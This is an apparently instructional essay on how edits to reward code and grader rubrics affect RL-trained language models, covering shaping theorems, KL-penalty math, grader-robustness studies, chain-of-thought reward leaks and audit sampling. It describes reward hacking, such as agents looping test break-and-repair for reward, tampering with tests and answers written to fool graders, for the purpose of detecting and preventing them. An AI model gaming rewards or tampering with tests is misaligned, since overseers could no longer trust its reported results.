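An edit to reward code changes numbers, so a developer can work out much of its effect before training. Some edits provably don't change which behavior earns the most reward. For others, a short calculation gives the direction and rough strength of the change.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A language model is a policy whose actions are words, or whole answers if we treat each answer as a single action. The return is the total reward over an episode, discounted by the factor γ. An optimal policy is one with the highest average return, and there may be several.

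### Edits that keep the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, the bonus for changes in potential from the previous section, is also safe. The potential can be any function Φ of the state. With discounting, a move from state s to state s′ earns

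γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The intermediate potentials still cancel, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows in a few lines. The first step earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second earns γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. After T steps, all that remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as the episode continues. (An episode that ends needs a final potential of zero, as before.) The second term depends only on where the episode started, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

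Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other bonus on transitions will change the best policy for some combination of reward and environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the developer would need an argument about that task to show that it's safe.

Suppose a coding agent works in steps and earns 0.1 times the change in the number of passing tests. Ignoring discounting, breaking a test loses the agent 0.1 and repairing it earns 0.1, so doing both earns nothing overall. An editor who finds the penalty discouraging might remove it by wrapping the change in `max(..., 0)`. The agent can then break and repair the same test forever, earning 0.1 each time. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points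 out that, with discounting, single steps around a loop can still earn positive amounts under correct shaping, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

A reviewer shouldn't assume that every method called "potential-based" has this guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that other researchers showed that a later method for converting bonuses into potential form could change the optimal policy.

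When a model gives one answer and gets one reward, the theorem implies that the developer can add any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt without changing which answer is best. For example, the developer could add 0.2 for every answer to a math question, right or wrong.

### Harmless on paper, different in training

Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum, and most language-model training adds other terms to the reward. Either can make an otherwise harmless edit change the learned behavior.

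With a KL penalty, rescaling the rewards can change what the model learns. Doubling every reward gives the objective 2r − β × KL, which is twice r − (β/2) × KL. The penalty's relative weight is therefore halved, and the model moves further from its starting behavior. But the training code may normalize rewards to a fixed range or spread before using them, which cancels the doubling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists normalization among the usual implementation details. Whether a one-character edit preserves meaning can therefore depend on which company's training code is used.

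Shaping doesn't change the optimal action probabilities, even when the objective also rewards the policy for being random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this holds because shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

A shaping bonus can still change how an agent reaches the optimum. Many agents learn a table or network of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The bonus therefore amounts to a different set of first guesses, which leads the agent to try different actions early on. After limited training, it may have settled on different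 behavior. This effect on learning is why Φ is useful to developers.

Shaping or rescaling a reward can change the trained model even though it leaves the best policy the same, so a shaped or rescaled reward is a poorer control than the five-line function with its useless limit removed.

### How much reward an edit can cost

Most edits in the previous section's table do change the best policy, so the next thing to work out is how bad the new policy could be. Suppose the edit changes no single reward by more than ε. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most

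ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) includes this as the reward part of a standard result. Now let π be the best policy for the original reward and π′ the best for the edited one, and write J for average return under the original reward and J′ for average return under the edited one. The loss from training on the edited reward is

J(π) − J(π′) = [J(π) − J′(π)] + [J′(π) − J′(π′)] + [J′(π′) − J(π′)]

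The first and third brackets each compare one policy under two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is at most zero because π′ is the best policy under J′. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

For a single answer with a single reward, the limit on lost return is 2ε. For a long task with γ = 0.99, the limit is 200ε, but returns are also larger. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and an edit of 0.01 per step can lower the return by at most 2.

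Small edits to a reward can do only a small amount of damage, as measured by the original reward. But if two kinds of behavior earn nearly the same original reward, a small edit can make a model switch entirely from one to the other with almost no loss in that reward.

### Near ties

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a safe one with a reward of 1.00 and an unsafe one with a reward of 0.98. An edit adds 0.03 to the unsafe answer's reward, raising it to 1.01. An optimizer with no KL penalty then switches from never giving the unsafe answer to always giving it. Measured by the original reward, the switch loses 0.02, well within the bound of 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

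Whether a reward edit changes which answer is best depends on the size of the edit relative to the gap in reward between the best answer and its rivals. If the best answer leads every other by more than 2ε, an edit that changes each answer's reward by at most ε cannot displace it. A developer can sometimes check this directly by listing pairs of answers where a swap would be serious and measuring the gap in reward between them.

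*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the general result. If the best action is unique for the original reward and for all rewards close to it, small changes in reward produce small changes in the optimal policy. If two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small edit can make any one of them the only best action. A policy that had spread its choices evenly over ten tied actions would then move 90% of its probability to that one action.

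Xu argues that ties are common in language models, since many wordings of an answer are equally good and a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect gives every correct answer the same score. A short solution ties with a long one, and an honest derivation ties with a lucky guess that has a made-up derivation attached. A small extra term in the reward then decides which one the model learns. Developers use this deliberately. One of Xu's examples is a penalty on answers that miss a target length, with a coefficient of only 0.0003 per token. The constant in the code is a poor guide to the size of an edit, because an answer that misses this target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3.

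Xu also tested the idea by training two copies of a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general quality. The only difference in training was what Xu calls a slight modification of the safety reward model. Scores shifted on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. This fits the theory, but Xu doesn't give the size of the edit as a value of ε, so we can't tell whether the shift was out of proportion to it. Xu also compared only one trained model for each version of the reward, so background variation may have contributed to the shift, although Xu reports similar training curves and final performance with a second training framework.

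### What a KL penalty does to a near tie

An optimizer under a KL penalty doesn't jump in this way. Its optimum, which the first section gave without a proof, is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. To see why, take any candidate policy q and write out the training objective:

Σ q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

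−β Σ q(y) × log[ q(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The bottom of the fraction is the claimed optimum times a constant Z, the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The objective is therefore

−β × KL(q ‖ π) + β log Z

The second term doesn't depend on q. The first is never positive and is zero only when q equals π, so π is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

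For comparing two answers, Z cancels and only the odds matter:

new odds = starting odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

In the near-tie example, suppose that the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β = 0.1, the original reward multiplies the odds of the safe answer by exp(0.02/0.1), about 1.22, which makes the safe share 55%. After the edit, the factor is exp(−0.01/0.1), about 0.90, and the share is 47.5%. Other values of β give very different results:

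| β | Safe share, original reward | Safe share, edited reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.02 | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| 0.005 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

The upper rows are stable, but the original reward also has little effect there. At β = 0.1, it moves the model only from 50% safe to 55%. A developer who wants the model to be reliably safe here needs either a small β, which makes the model sensitive to small edits, or a wider gap between the two rewards. The wider gap is clearly better. If the safe answer were worth 1.00 and the unsafe one 0.50, the model would be 99.3% safe at β = 0.1, and the same edit would lower that only to 99.1%.

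Xu proves a general limit for objectives that reward randomness, which are equivalent to the objective used here. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most ε/(2β(1 − γ)). For a single answer with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the limit is 15 percentage points, and the actual change was 7.5. For a long task with the same β and ε but γ = 0.99, the limit is 1,500 percentage points. Because a probability can't change by more than 100 points, the limit is informative for such a task only when edits are below 0.002.

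*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern when a checker sometimes passes wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to zero if the checker is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, and to one if the reverse is true. With any penalty, the share settles between zero and one, but if wrong answers are more likely to pass, it approaches one as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

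Normalization can undo the protection by widening a narrow reward gap before it reaches the model. Suppose the training code takes the answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward, divides by the standard deviation and applies the KL penalty separately. If half the answers score 1.00 and half 0.98, their normalized rewards are +1 and −1. After the edit reverses which half scores higher, they are −1 and +1. Normalization has widened the gap from 0.02 to 2, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answers by about 485 million.

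The odds formula also applies to stray bonuses. With β = 0.02, a bonus of 0.1 for an irrelevant feature multiplies the feature's odds by exp(5), about 148. A feature that appeared in one answer in a thousand would appear in 13% of them. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is only 2.7.

Dividing the formula for the edited reward by the formula for the original gives a more convenient version:

edited optimum ∝ original optimum × exp(change in reward / β)

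The developer usually already has a model trained on the original reward. If that model is close to the optimum, they can estimate the edit's effect without further training by sampling answers from the model, computing how much the edit changes each answer's reward, and reweighting each answer by exp(change/β). In the example, 45% of the original model's answers are unsafe, and the edit multiplies their weight by exp(0.3), or 1.35. The safe share is again 47.5%. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few answers with large changes carry nearly all the weight, and the sample may not include any of them.

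### A small average error can still produce a bad policy

The value-loss bound uses the largest change in reward over all possible answers. Developers who test a reward usually measure an average over a sample, which is much weaker evidence.

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers deserve a reward of 1 and get it, while the other 1 in 1,000 deserve 0.5 but get 1.5. The average error is only 0.001, so the reward would look excellent on almost any test set. But with β = 0.05, the overrated answers' 0.5 lead in reward over the others multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and they become 96% of the trained model's output. The average deserved reward falls from nearly 1 to about 0.52. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a loss of up to 2 because the largest error is 1.

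Training makes the model produce more of whatever the reward overrates, so a test on the starting model's answers stops being representative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a well-known measurement of this effect. As a model moved away from its starting point, its score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while its score from a stronger "gold" reward model rose at first and then fell.

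A KL penalty helps only if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls quickly with its size, loosening the penalty lets the true quality of the optimal policy rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that this chance falls slowly, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

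An example shows how the heavy-tailed case can happen. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward overrates that answer by 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise answers as before has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the starting model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.015, while the average reward rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with the light-tailed case, but warned that future sources of reward might not be. For this reason, an edit that removes a limit on the reward, such as the `max` in the five-line function or its counterpart at the upper end, is worth checking even if the limit applies to almost no answers in a test set.

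### Distances between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another and measuring the size of the difference doesn't reliably show how differently they rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward R and 1000 × R are far apart by this measure but rank all policies the same way, while 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are very close together but rank them in opposite ways. Flipping the sign of a term with a small weight is an edit of the second kind.

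EPIC, a distance by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first removes the differences that shaping can cause. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters are random actions and states. If a shaping bonus raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the two. The same happens for s′. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so the distance is 0 for harmless edits. It is 1 for a reversed reward.

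Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by training on the wrong reward. Their limit includes a factor K for how badly the sampled transitions underrepresent those that optimal policies make. If the developer samples all transitions equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and there are so many possible texts that the limit is too loose to be useful. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC also performs poorly when the sample leaves out many transitions.

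STARC is a family of distances with stronger guarantees than EPIC. It also removes shaping and rescaling, and it ignores changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Two rewards have distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC guarantees neither the upper nor the lower bound. STARC has to use information about how the environment responds to actions to get these bounds. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance could give a lower bound in every environment, since in some the agent's actions make no difference.

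In tests on small random environments, with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the EPIC distance correlated at 0.778 with the actual loss, and a STARC distance built in the same way correlated at 0.856. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates were in the right order, so the method could still rank edits by size, but it would not have identified the shaped copy as harmless.

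Even a perfect distance measure would miss the near tie. If the safe and unsafe answers are the only two, the edit reverses their order and the EPIC distance is 1, the maximum. If we add a third answer, gibberish worth 0, and weight all three equally, the distance drops to about 0.013 because both rewards score the gibberish far below the other answers. An optimizer without a penalty still switches from always safe to always unsafe. The distance correctly reflects how little of the available reward is lost in the switch, but it doesn't show the change in behavior, which is what the developer wanted to know about.

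### What the theory leaves out

All of these results concern optimal policies, but a training run finds its policy by trial and error and can only reward what the model tries. If an exploit appears once in ten million attempts and the run has one million, the model has about a 10% chance of ever producing it, however large the bonus. A run with a different seed, or with a starting model that explores slightly more, might find it early and end up close to what the formula predicts. Xu adds that the random choice of training examples disturbs the policy throughout training, and when several policies are nearly tied, this noise can determine which one the model learns.

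The KL formula also leaves out generalization, which is a larger gap. Its proof treats each prompt separately, so changing the reward for one prompt has no effect on the answers to any other. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. OpenAI's creature words spread to conversations where the reward never applied, which the formula rules out.

Edits to rubrics and constitutions are harder to analyze because a change in wording has no ε. Changing "must" to "should" alters one word, but the text doesn't show how much the reward changes. With a rubric, the developer can have the grader score the same answers under both versions and use the differences in the formulas above. These differences cover only the answers scored, and they include the grader's own inconsistency. The value-loss bound requires the largest change over all possible answers, which remains unknown. A constitution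 used in midtraining has no reward change to measure, because training on documents involves no reward.

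## Testing the grader before training

A developer can measure how a rubric edit changes the reward on particular answers without training anything. They collect a few hundred answers, have the grader score each one under both the original and the edited specification, and count the verdicts that changed. The test takes a few hundred extra calls to the grader.

The developer should decide beforehand how many verdicts each edit ought to change. Paraphrasing or reordering the criteria should change none, while reversing a criterion should change all of them. Many real edits fall in between. For instance, changing "must" to "should" may turn some failures into passes but shouldn't turn any pass into a failure.

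A language model can also give different verdicts on the same input, so the developer needs to score the answers twice under the unedited text to measure how often verdicts change without an edit. Only changes beyond that rate count as an effect of the edit.

### A worked example

Suppose a medical rubric includes the item "The answer tells the user to see a doctor if the cough lasts more than three weeks". The developer has 100 answers to questions about coughs and makes two mutants of the item. The paraphrase reads "The answer advises a visit to a doctor for any cough that persists beyond three weeks". The reversal changes "tells" to "does not tell". With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

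| | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same text, scored again** | 98 | 2 |
| **Meaning preserved** (paraphrase) | 94 | 6 |
| **Meaning reversed** ("does not tell") | 30 | 70 |

The two lower rows apply the two-by-two table from the first section to the grader instead of the trained model. A perfect grader would change no verdicts under the paraphrase and all 100 under the reversal.

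With only 100 answers, the difference between six changes and two could easily be luck. The developer would need about 370 answers in each comparison for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2% and 6%. The 30 unchanged verdicts under the reversal are much clearer evidence of a problem. Every answer satisfies exactly one of the two versions, so the developer knows without any human labels that at least one verdict on each of those 30 answers is wrong.

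It also helps to read the answers whose verdicts changed. If the six have nothing in common, the changes mostly add noise to the reward. If all six give the limit as "21 days", the grader is reacting to that phrase, and training could teach the model to use or avoid it. The effect might be large. If the item makes up three tenths of the total reward, one changed verdict moves an answer's reward by 0.3. With β = 0.1, that multiplies or divides the answer's odds by exp(3), about 20, according to the formula from the previous section.

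### Rewording a rule

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran this kind of test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using graders that decide whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe under a written policy. They used up to 500 records and four inexpensive models. Three people checked that each rewrite of the policy kept its meaning, including the strength of each rule, what it covered and its exceptions. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. For three of the four graders, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions out of their rules and into a section at the front, an edit someone could easily make when tidying up a constitution.

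Ambiguous records explain only part of this, since 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear-cut records. A more capable grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often than its background rate. Weng and colleagues still consider it a weakness that 31% of this grader's changed verdicts were on clear-cut records, but those changes could be noise, since its overall rate of change was no higher than background.

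Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 graders on 880 items and scored each item twice under each of two wordings. In one pair, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". On all four tasks, changing the wording reduced agreement more than repeating the same wording did. The loss was largest when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. This gives developers a reason to prefer a yes-or-no question to a five-point scale when they can use either.

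Subtracting the background rate can also make a very noisy grader look stable, because it already disagrees with itself so often that rewording can't lower its agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the result when a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its supposedly equivalent instructions swapped the meanings of the answers. A grader that followed both instructions correctly would have looked inconsistent, so it is worth checking that an edit preserves the meaning before attributing inconsistency to the grader.

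*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a much smaller sample but more repetition, comparing two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two graders and running each combination 20 times. The answer the grader preferred most often differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 question-grader pairs. Repetition removes much of the noise, but the majority preference of a nearly evenly split grader can still change by chance.

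The sentence structure of a criterion can also change a grader's verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms. The plain statement and the double negative were equivalent, as were the versions with a condition and with an exception. Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases. One criterion required the counselor to end with a summary, and its Korean double-negative form was "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In one conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but it applied the rule backwards and marked a violation.

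These rates include background noise, which Han and Kim measured separately but did not subtract. On their constructed test cases with Korean rubrics, GPT-5.4 nano was the least self-consistent model and also changed its verdict most often, in 24.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most consistent and changed its verdict in 3.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict between the plain and double-negative forms in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. The Claude models may have had an advantage, because Claude drafted all the test materials and no person reviewed them beforehand. Still, writing requirements as plain statements takes no extra work and removes one source of error.

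*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system meant to make graders less sensitive to wording. A model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, the grader fills it in with supporting quotations, and a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into a score. The researchers tested RULERS with GPT-4o-mini on four collections of human-scored texts. They used the standard rubric, a paraphrase and a version with the same text in the opposite order, all meant to have the same meaning. RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable across the three versions, while the agreement of methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more.

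Stable agreement with people is weaker evidence than a low count of changed verdicts, because two versions of a rubric can match human scores equally well on average but disagree with each other about many essays. The paraphrase may also have changed the rubric's meaning. In an example from Hong and colleagues, an explanation that is "completely logical" became writing with "flawless reasoning", which arguably sets a higher standard.

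*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) tested a much larger rewrite. In its method, language models compare each other's answers against a constitution, and the comparisons are combined into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. Across the five constitutions, the standard deviation of any model's rating was at most 16 points, and no constitution seemed to favor the model that wrote it. A 16-point difference is about a 10% change in the score behind the rating. By comparison, five models' ratings on a constitution about kindness ranged from 1419 to 1567.

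This is compatible with the other results because the ratings average many comparisons, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The experiment shows that rankings can survive extensive rewording, but it doesn't show that individual verdicts do, which matters because reinforcement learning rewards individual answers. Scattered errors partly cancel during training too, but errors that consistently favor some feature of an answer do not.

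### Reversing a rule

A grader that passes every answer would be perfectly stable under paraphrase. The developer therefore also needs edits that should change the verdict.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, each with grading criteria written by clinicians. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the criteria, and checked the results by hand. A single grader, Qwen2.5-7B, then scored the same answers under both versions. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

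These rates are very low, but grader error may not be the only cause. "Discourages the user from seeing a doctor" is the opposite of "tells the user to see a doctor", but an answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so an unchanged verdict would be correct. If many of the reversed criteria were of this kind, and Gemma's answers left out more topics than LLaMA's, this could also explain part of the gap between the two rates. A strict negation, such as "does not tell the user to see a doctor", avoids the problem because any answer that fails the original criterion meets the negated one.

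Bagaria and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B to write two answers for the same criterion, one that met it and one that violated it. The grader's verdict differed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Mistral-7B may not have written every answer as instructed. But in a separate experiment, a classifier that saw only the text of a criterion predicted the grader's verdict better than chance. This is consistent with the grader reacting partly to a criterion's wording, though some criteria may simply be harder to meet.

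Newer graders respond much more to changes in a rule. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. Even 32% is more than three times the largest effect of a cosmetic rewrite. For this edit, that suggests graders react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the reactions are comparable. Switching from strict to lenient was a larger edit than reversing one criterion, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

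Smaller changes of meaning are harder for graders to detect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven graders on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They edited the claims but not the criterion, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger. Each grader's threshold was set so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after cosmetic edits. On average, 94.5% did, but only 31.9% of verdicts changed when an edit made the claim stronger. Strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21% of the time.

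The annotators also found that some supposedly cosmetic edits added phrases like "as is well known", which made claims the evidence didn't support. In the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated claims, most annotators judged that the edit had changed the claim's strength for 67.4% of them. After Chen and colleagues added an automatic filter for such phrases, the figure fell to 10.9%. Developers who use a language model to write paraphrases will probably see similar problems.

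A reward model has no rubric to edit when it scores, so researchers can test it only by editing the answers. *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models also performed worse after meaning-preserving changes to their inputs. Edited answers can also be reused. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) planted defects in software design diagrams and checked whether graders caught them. Once the researchers had the defects and a rule for deciding whether a grader had caught them, they could test each new grader or prompt automatically.

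### Adding a definition

Developers also add explanations to rules, which should make verdicts more consistent. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, measured how much written definitions change ratings on a different task, placing political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Gemini and Grok rated the parties twice, first with only the names of each scale's two ends and then with written definitions. Across 376 pairs of ratings, the average change was 1.79 points, and 19% of ratings moved by three points or more. One model moved Israel's Likud party from +4 to −3 on commitment to liberal democracy after the definition specified that the scale also covered how a party uses power.

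The average gap between the two models narrowed from 2.81 to 2.50 points. In a larger comparison with eight models, it narrowed similarly, from 2.43 to 2.12. Gara argues that a purely arbitrary shift would not have brought independent raters closer together, but acknowledges that the raters may have converged on an assumption built into the definitions. Some of the 1.79 points may also be background variation, because the comparison doesn't include a repeat of the first round without definitions.

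In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made graders agree more with each other but not with people. A developer who edits a rubric until several graders agree may only be finding wording that they all misread in the same way.

Disagreement can also reveal an ambiguous rule. Gara's full panel of nine models split over whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew Syria's government and then formed its own, was for or against "the regime". Five models gave ratings of −9 or −10, and four gave ratings between +7 and +8. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about which government "the regime" referred to. Averaging the ratings would have given a number close to zero and hidden the problem. When graders split this way over a clause in a constitution, the people who wrote the clause have to decide what they meant.

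### Unit and property tests for reward code

Ordinary reward code gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so a developer can test it without measuring random variation. A unit test checks one input against one expected output, while a property test checks a rule over many inputs and is therefore better at finding faults that appear only for some values.

In the five-line reward from the first section, an attempt that tampers with the tests should never score higher than an honest attempt that passes none. A unit test of this rule that uses 5 of 10 tests passed would miss the mutant with the halved penalty, because tampering then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as the honest attempt. A property test tries the other values too:

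```python
for total in range(1, 51):
    for passed in range(total + 1):
        assert reward(passed, total, True) <= reward(0, total, False)
```

This test covers 1,325 combinations and fails for the mutant as soon as `passed` exceeds half of `total`. Starting the outer loop at 0 would also expose the crash on a task with no tests.

Another useful property to test is that a better result never lowers the reward. For OpenAI's 2019 code, such a test would have raised the reward model's score, held the KL penalty fixed, and checked that the training reward went up. It would have failed as soon as the refactor flipped the reward's sign.

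Property tests can also check that the reward ignores what it should. If the chain of thought shouldn't affect the reward, changing it should leave the reward the same. Redwood Research proposed this test after chains of thought accidentally leaked into the reward at Anthropic. The developer samples recorded attempts, alters only the chain of thought in each, and recomputes the reward. If the grader is deterministic code, a single difference proves a leak. A language model's scores can vary even when it grades the same attempt twice, so the developer has to look for differences larger than that variation.

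The choice of replacement text affects which biases the test can detect. Swapping in ordinary reasoning from another attempt would reveal a grader that generally gives higher scores to confident or tidy reasoning. It could miss a grader that only marks down admissions of bad intent, since ordinary reasoning rarely contains any. To test for that, the developer should insert an admission, such as "I'll edit the tests so that they pass".

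Detecting a small effect takes many attempts. If access to the reasoning raises a grader's disagreement with itself from 3% to 4%, the developer would need about 5,300 attempts in each comparison for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In its review of OpenAI's leak, Redwood Research guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, a 1% effect on the 1.5% of training with the leak would still have changed the reward for 1.5 billion tokens. To estimate how much of the training signal comes from the leak, Redwood suggested dividing the average difference in reward, with and without access to the reasoning, by the standard deviation of the rewards.

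If the developer only needs to know whether the grader receives the reasoning, they can plant a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's exact input. This avoids the noise entirely and finds a leak even if the leaked text doesn't affect the grader's output.

### How many samples to audit

People can also find leaks by reading what the grader receives. Redwood Research thought that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger leak, provided the auditors knew that the chain of thought wasn't supposed to be there. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples all miss it is

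(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one faulty episode, the developer needs about 3/p samples. The leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI give three very different cases:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

An audit that finds no instance of a fault in 100 samples shows only that the fault probably affects less than 3% of episodes. This estimate assumes that the auditor recognizes the fault every time. An auditor who misses it half the time needs twice as many samples for the same estimate.

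No one will read 30,000 samples carefully, but a program can search them for a planted string or for text copied from the reasoning. Choosing samples deliberately can also reduce how many are needed. A training run may use a thousand environments, each with its own tasks and reward code. If a fault affects every episode in one environment, reading one sample from each environment will find it, even if the faulty one supplies only 0.01% of all episodes. This also works before training starts, when there is no representative sample of episodes.

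Redwood Research suggested focusing some audits on influential parts of training, such as the end, where most of Anthropic's smaller leak occurred. If a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes but occurs only in the last 1% of them, it affects 1% of the episodes in that part, so about 300 samples from there are enough to find it. But the developer has to guess where to look, and would still miss a fault elsewhere.

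### Answers that training has yet to produce

All these tests use existing answers, and a grader that is stable on those may fail on answers optimized against it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may exploit any difference that its grader can't detect. If removing "may" from a claim leaves the verdict unchanged four times out of five, the grader does little to discourage overconfidence. Even a small bonus for confident prose elsewhere in the reward could then lead the model to drop most of its hedges.

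A developer can partly anticipate this by sampling hundreds of answers to each prompt, keeping the few that the grader scores highest, and having people read them. This imitates a small amount of training and often takes much less compute, but it will still miss very rare exploits. The developer can also write answers meant to fool the grader, for example by falsely claiming to meet every criterion, and add them to the fixed set.

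After training begins, the developer can repeat the grader tests on answers from the partly trained model. OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought and actions while the model trained on programming tasks, and found that GPT-4o effectively flagged attempts to subvert the tasks' tests. The developer can add such attempts to the fixed set and check whether the grader still rewards them after each edit to the specification.

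## Designing a retraining comparison

After testing the grader, the developer trains models on the original specification and on the mutant, then compares their behavior. Results vary by seed, so the developer needs several runs of each version and a rule for deciding when the difference between versions is too large to be explained by seed alone.

### Ten pairs of agents

Thomas and colleagues' tool µPRL shows how to do this with agents for games and simulated robots, which are cheap enough to train many times. For each mutant, the procedure has five steps:

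1. Train ten agents on the original program and ten on the mutant. Each original agent shares its seed with one mutant agent, so both meet the same sequence of starting situations during training.
2. Run both agents in each pair on the same number of test situations, and count successes and failures.
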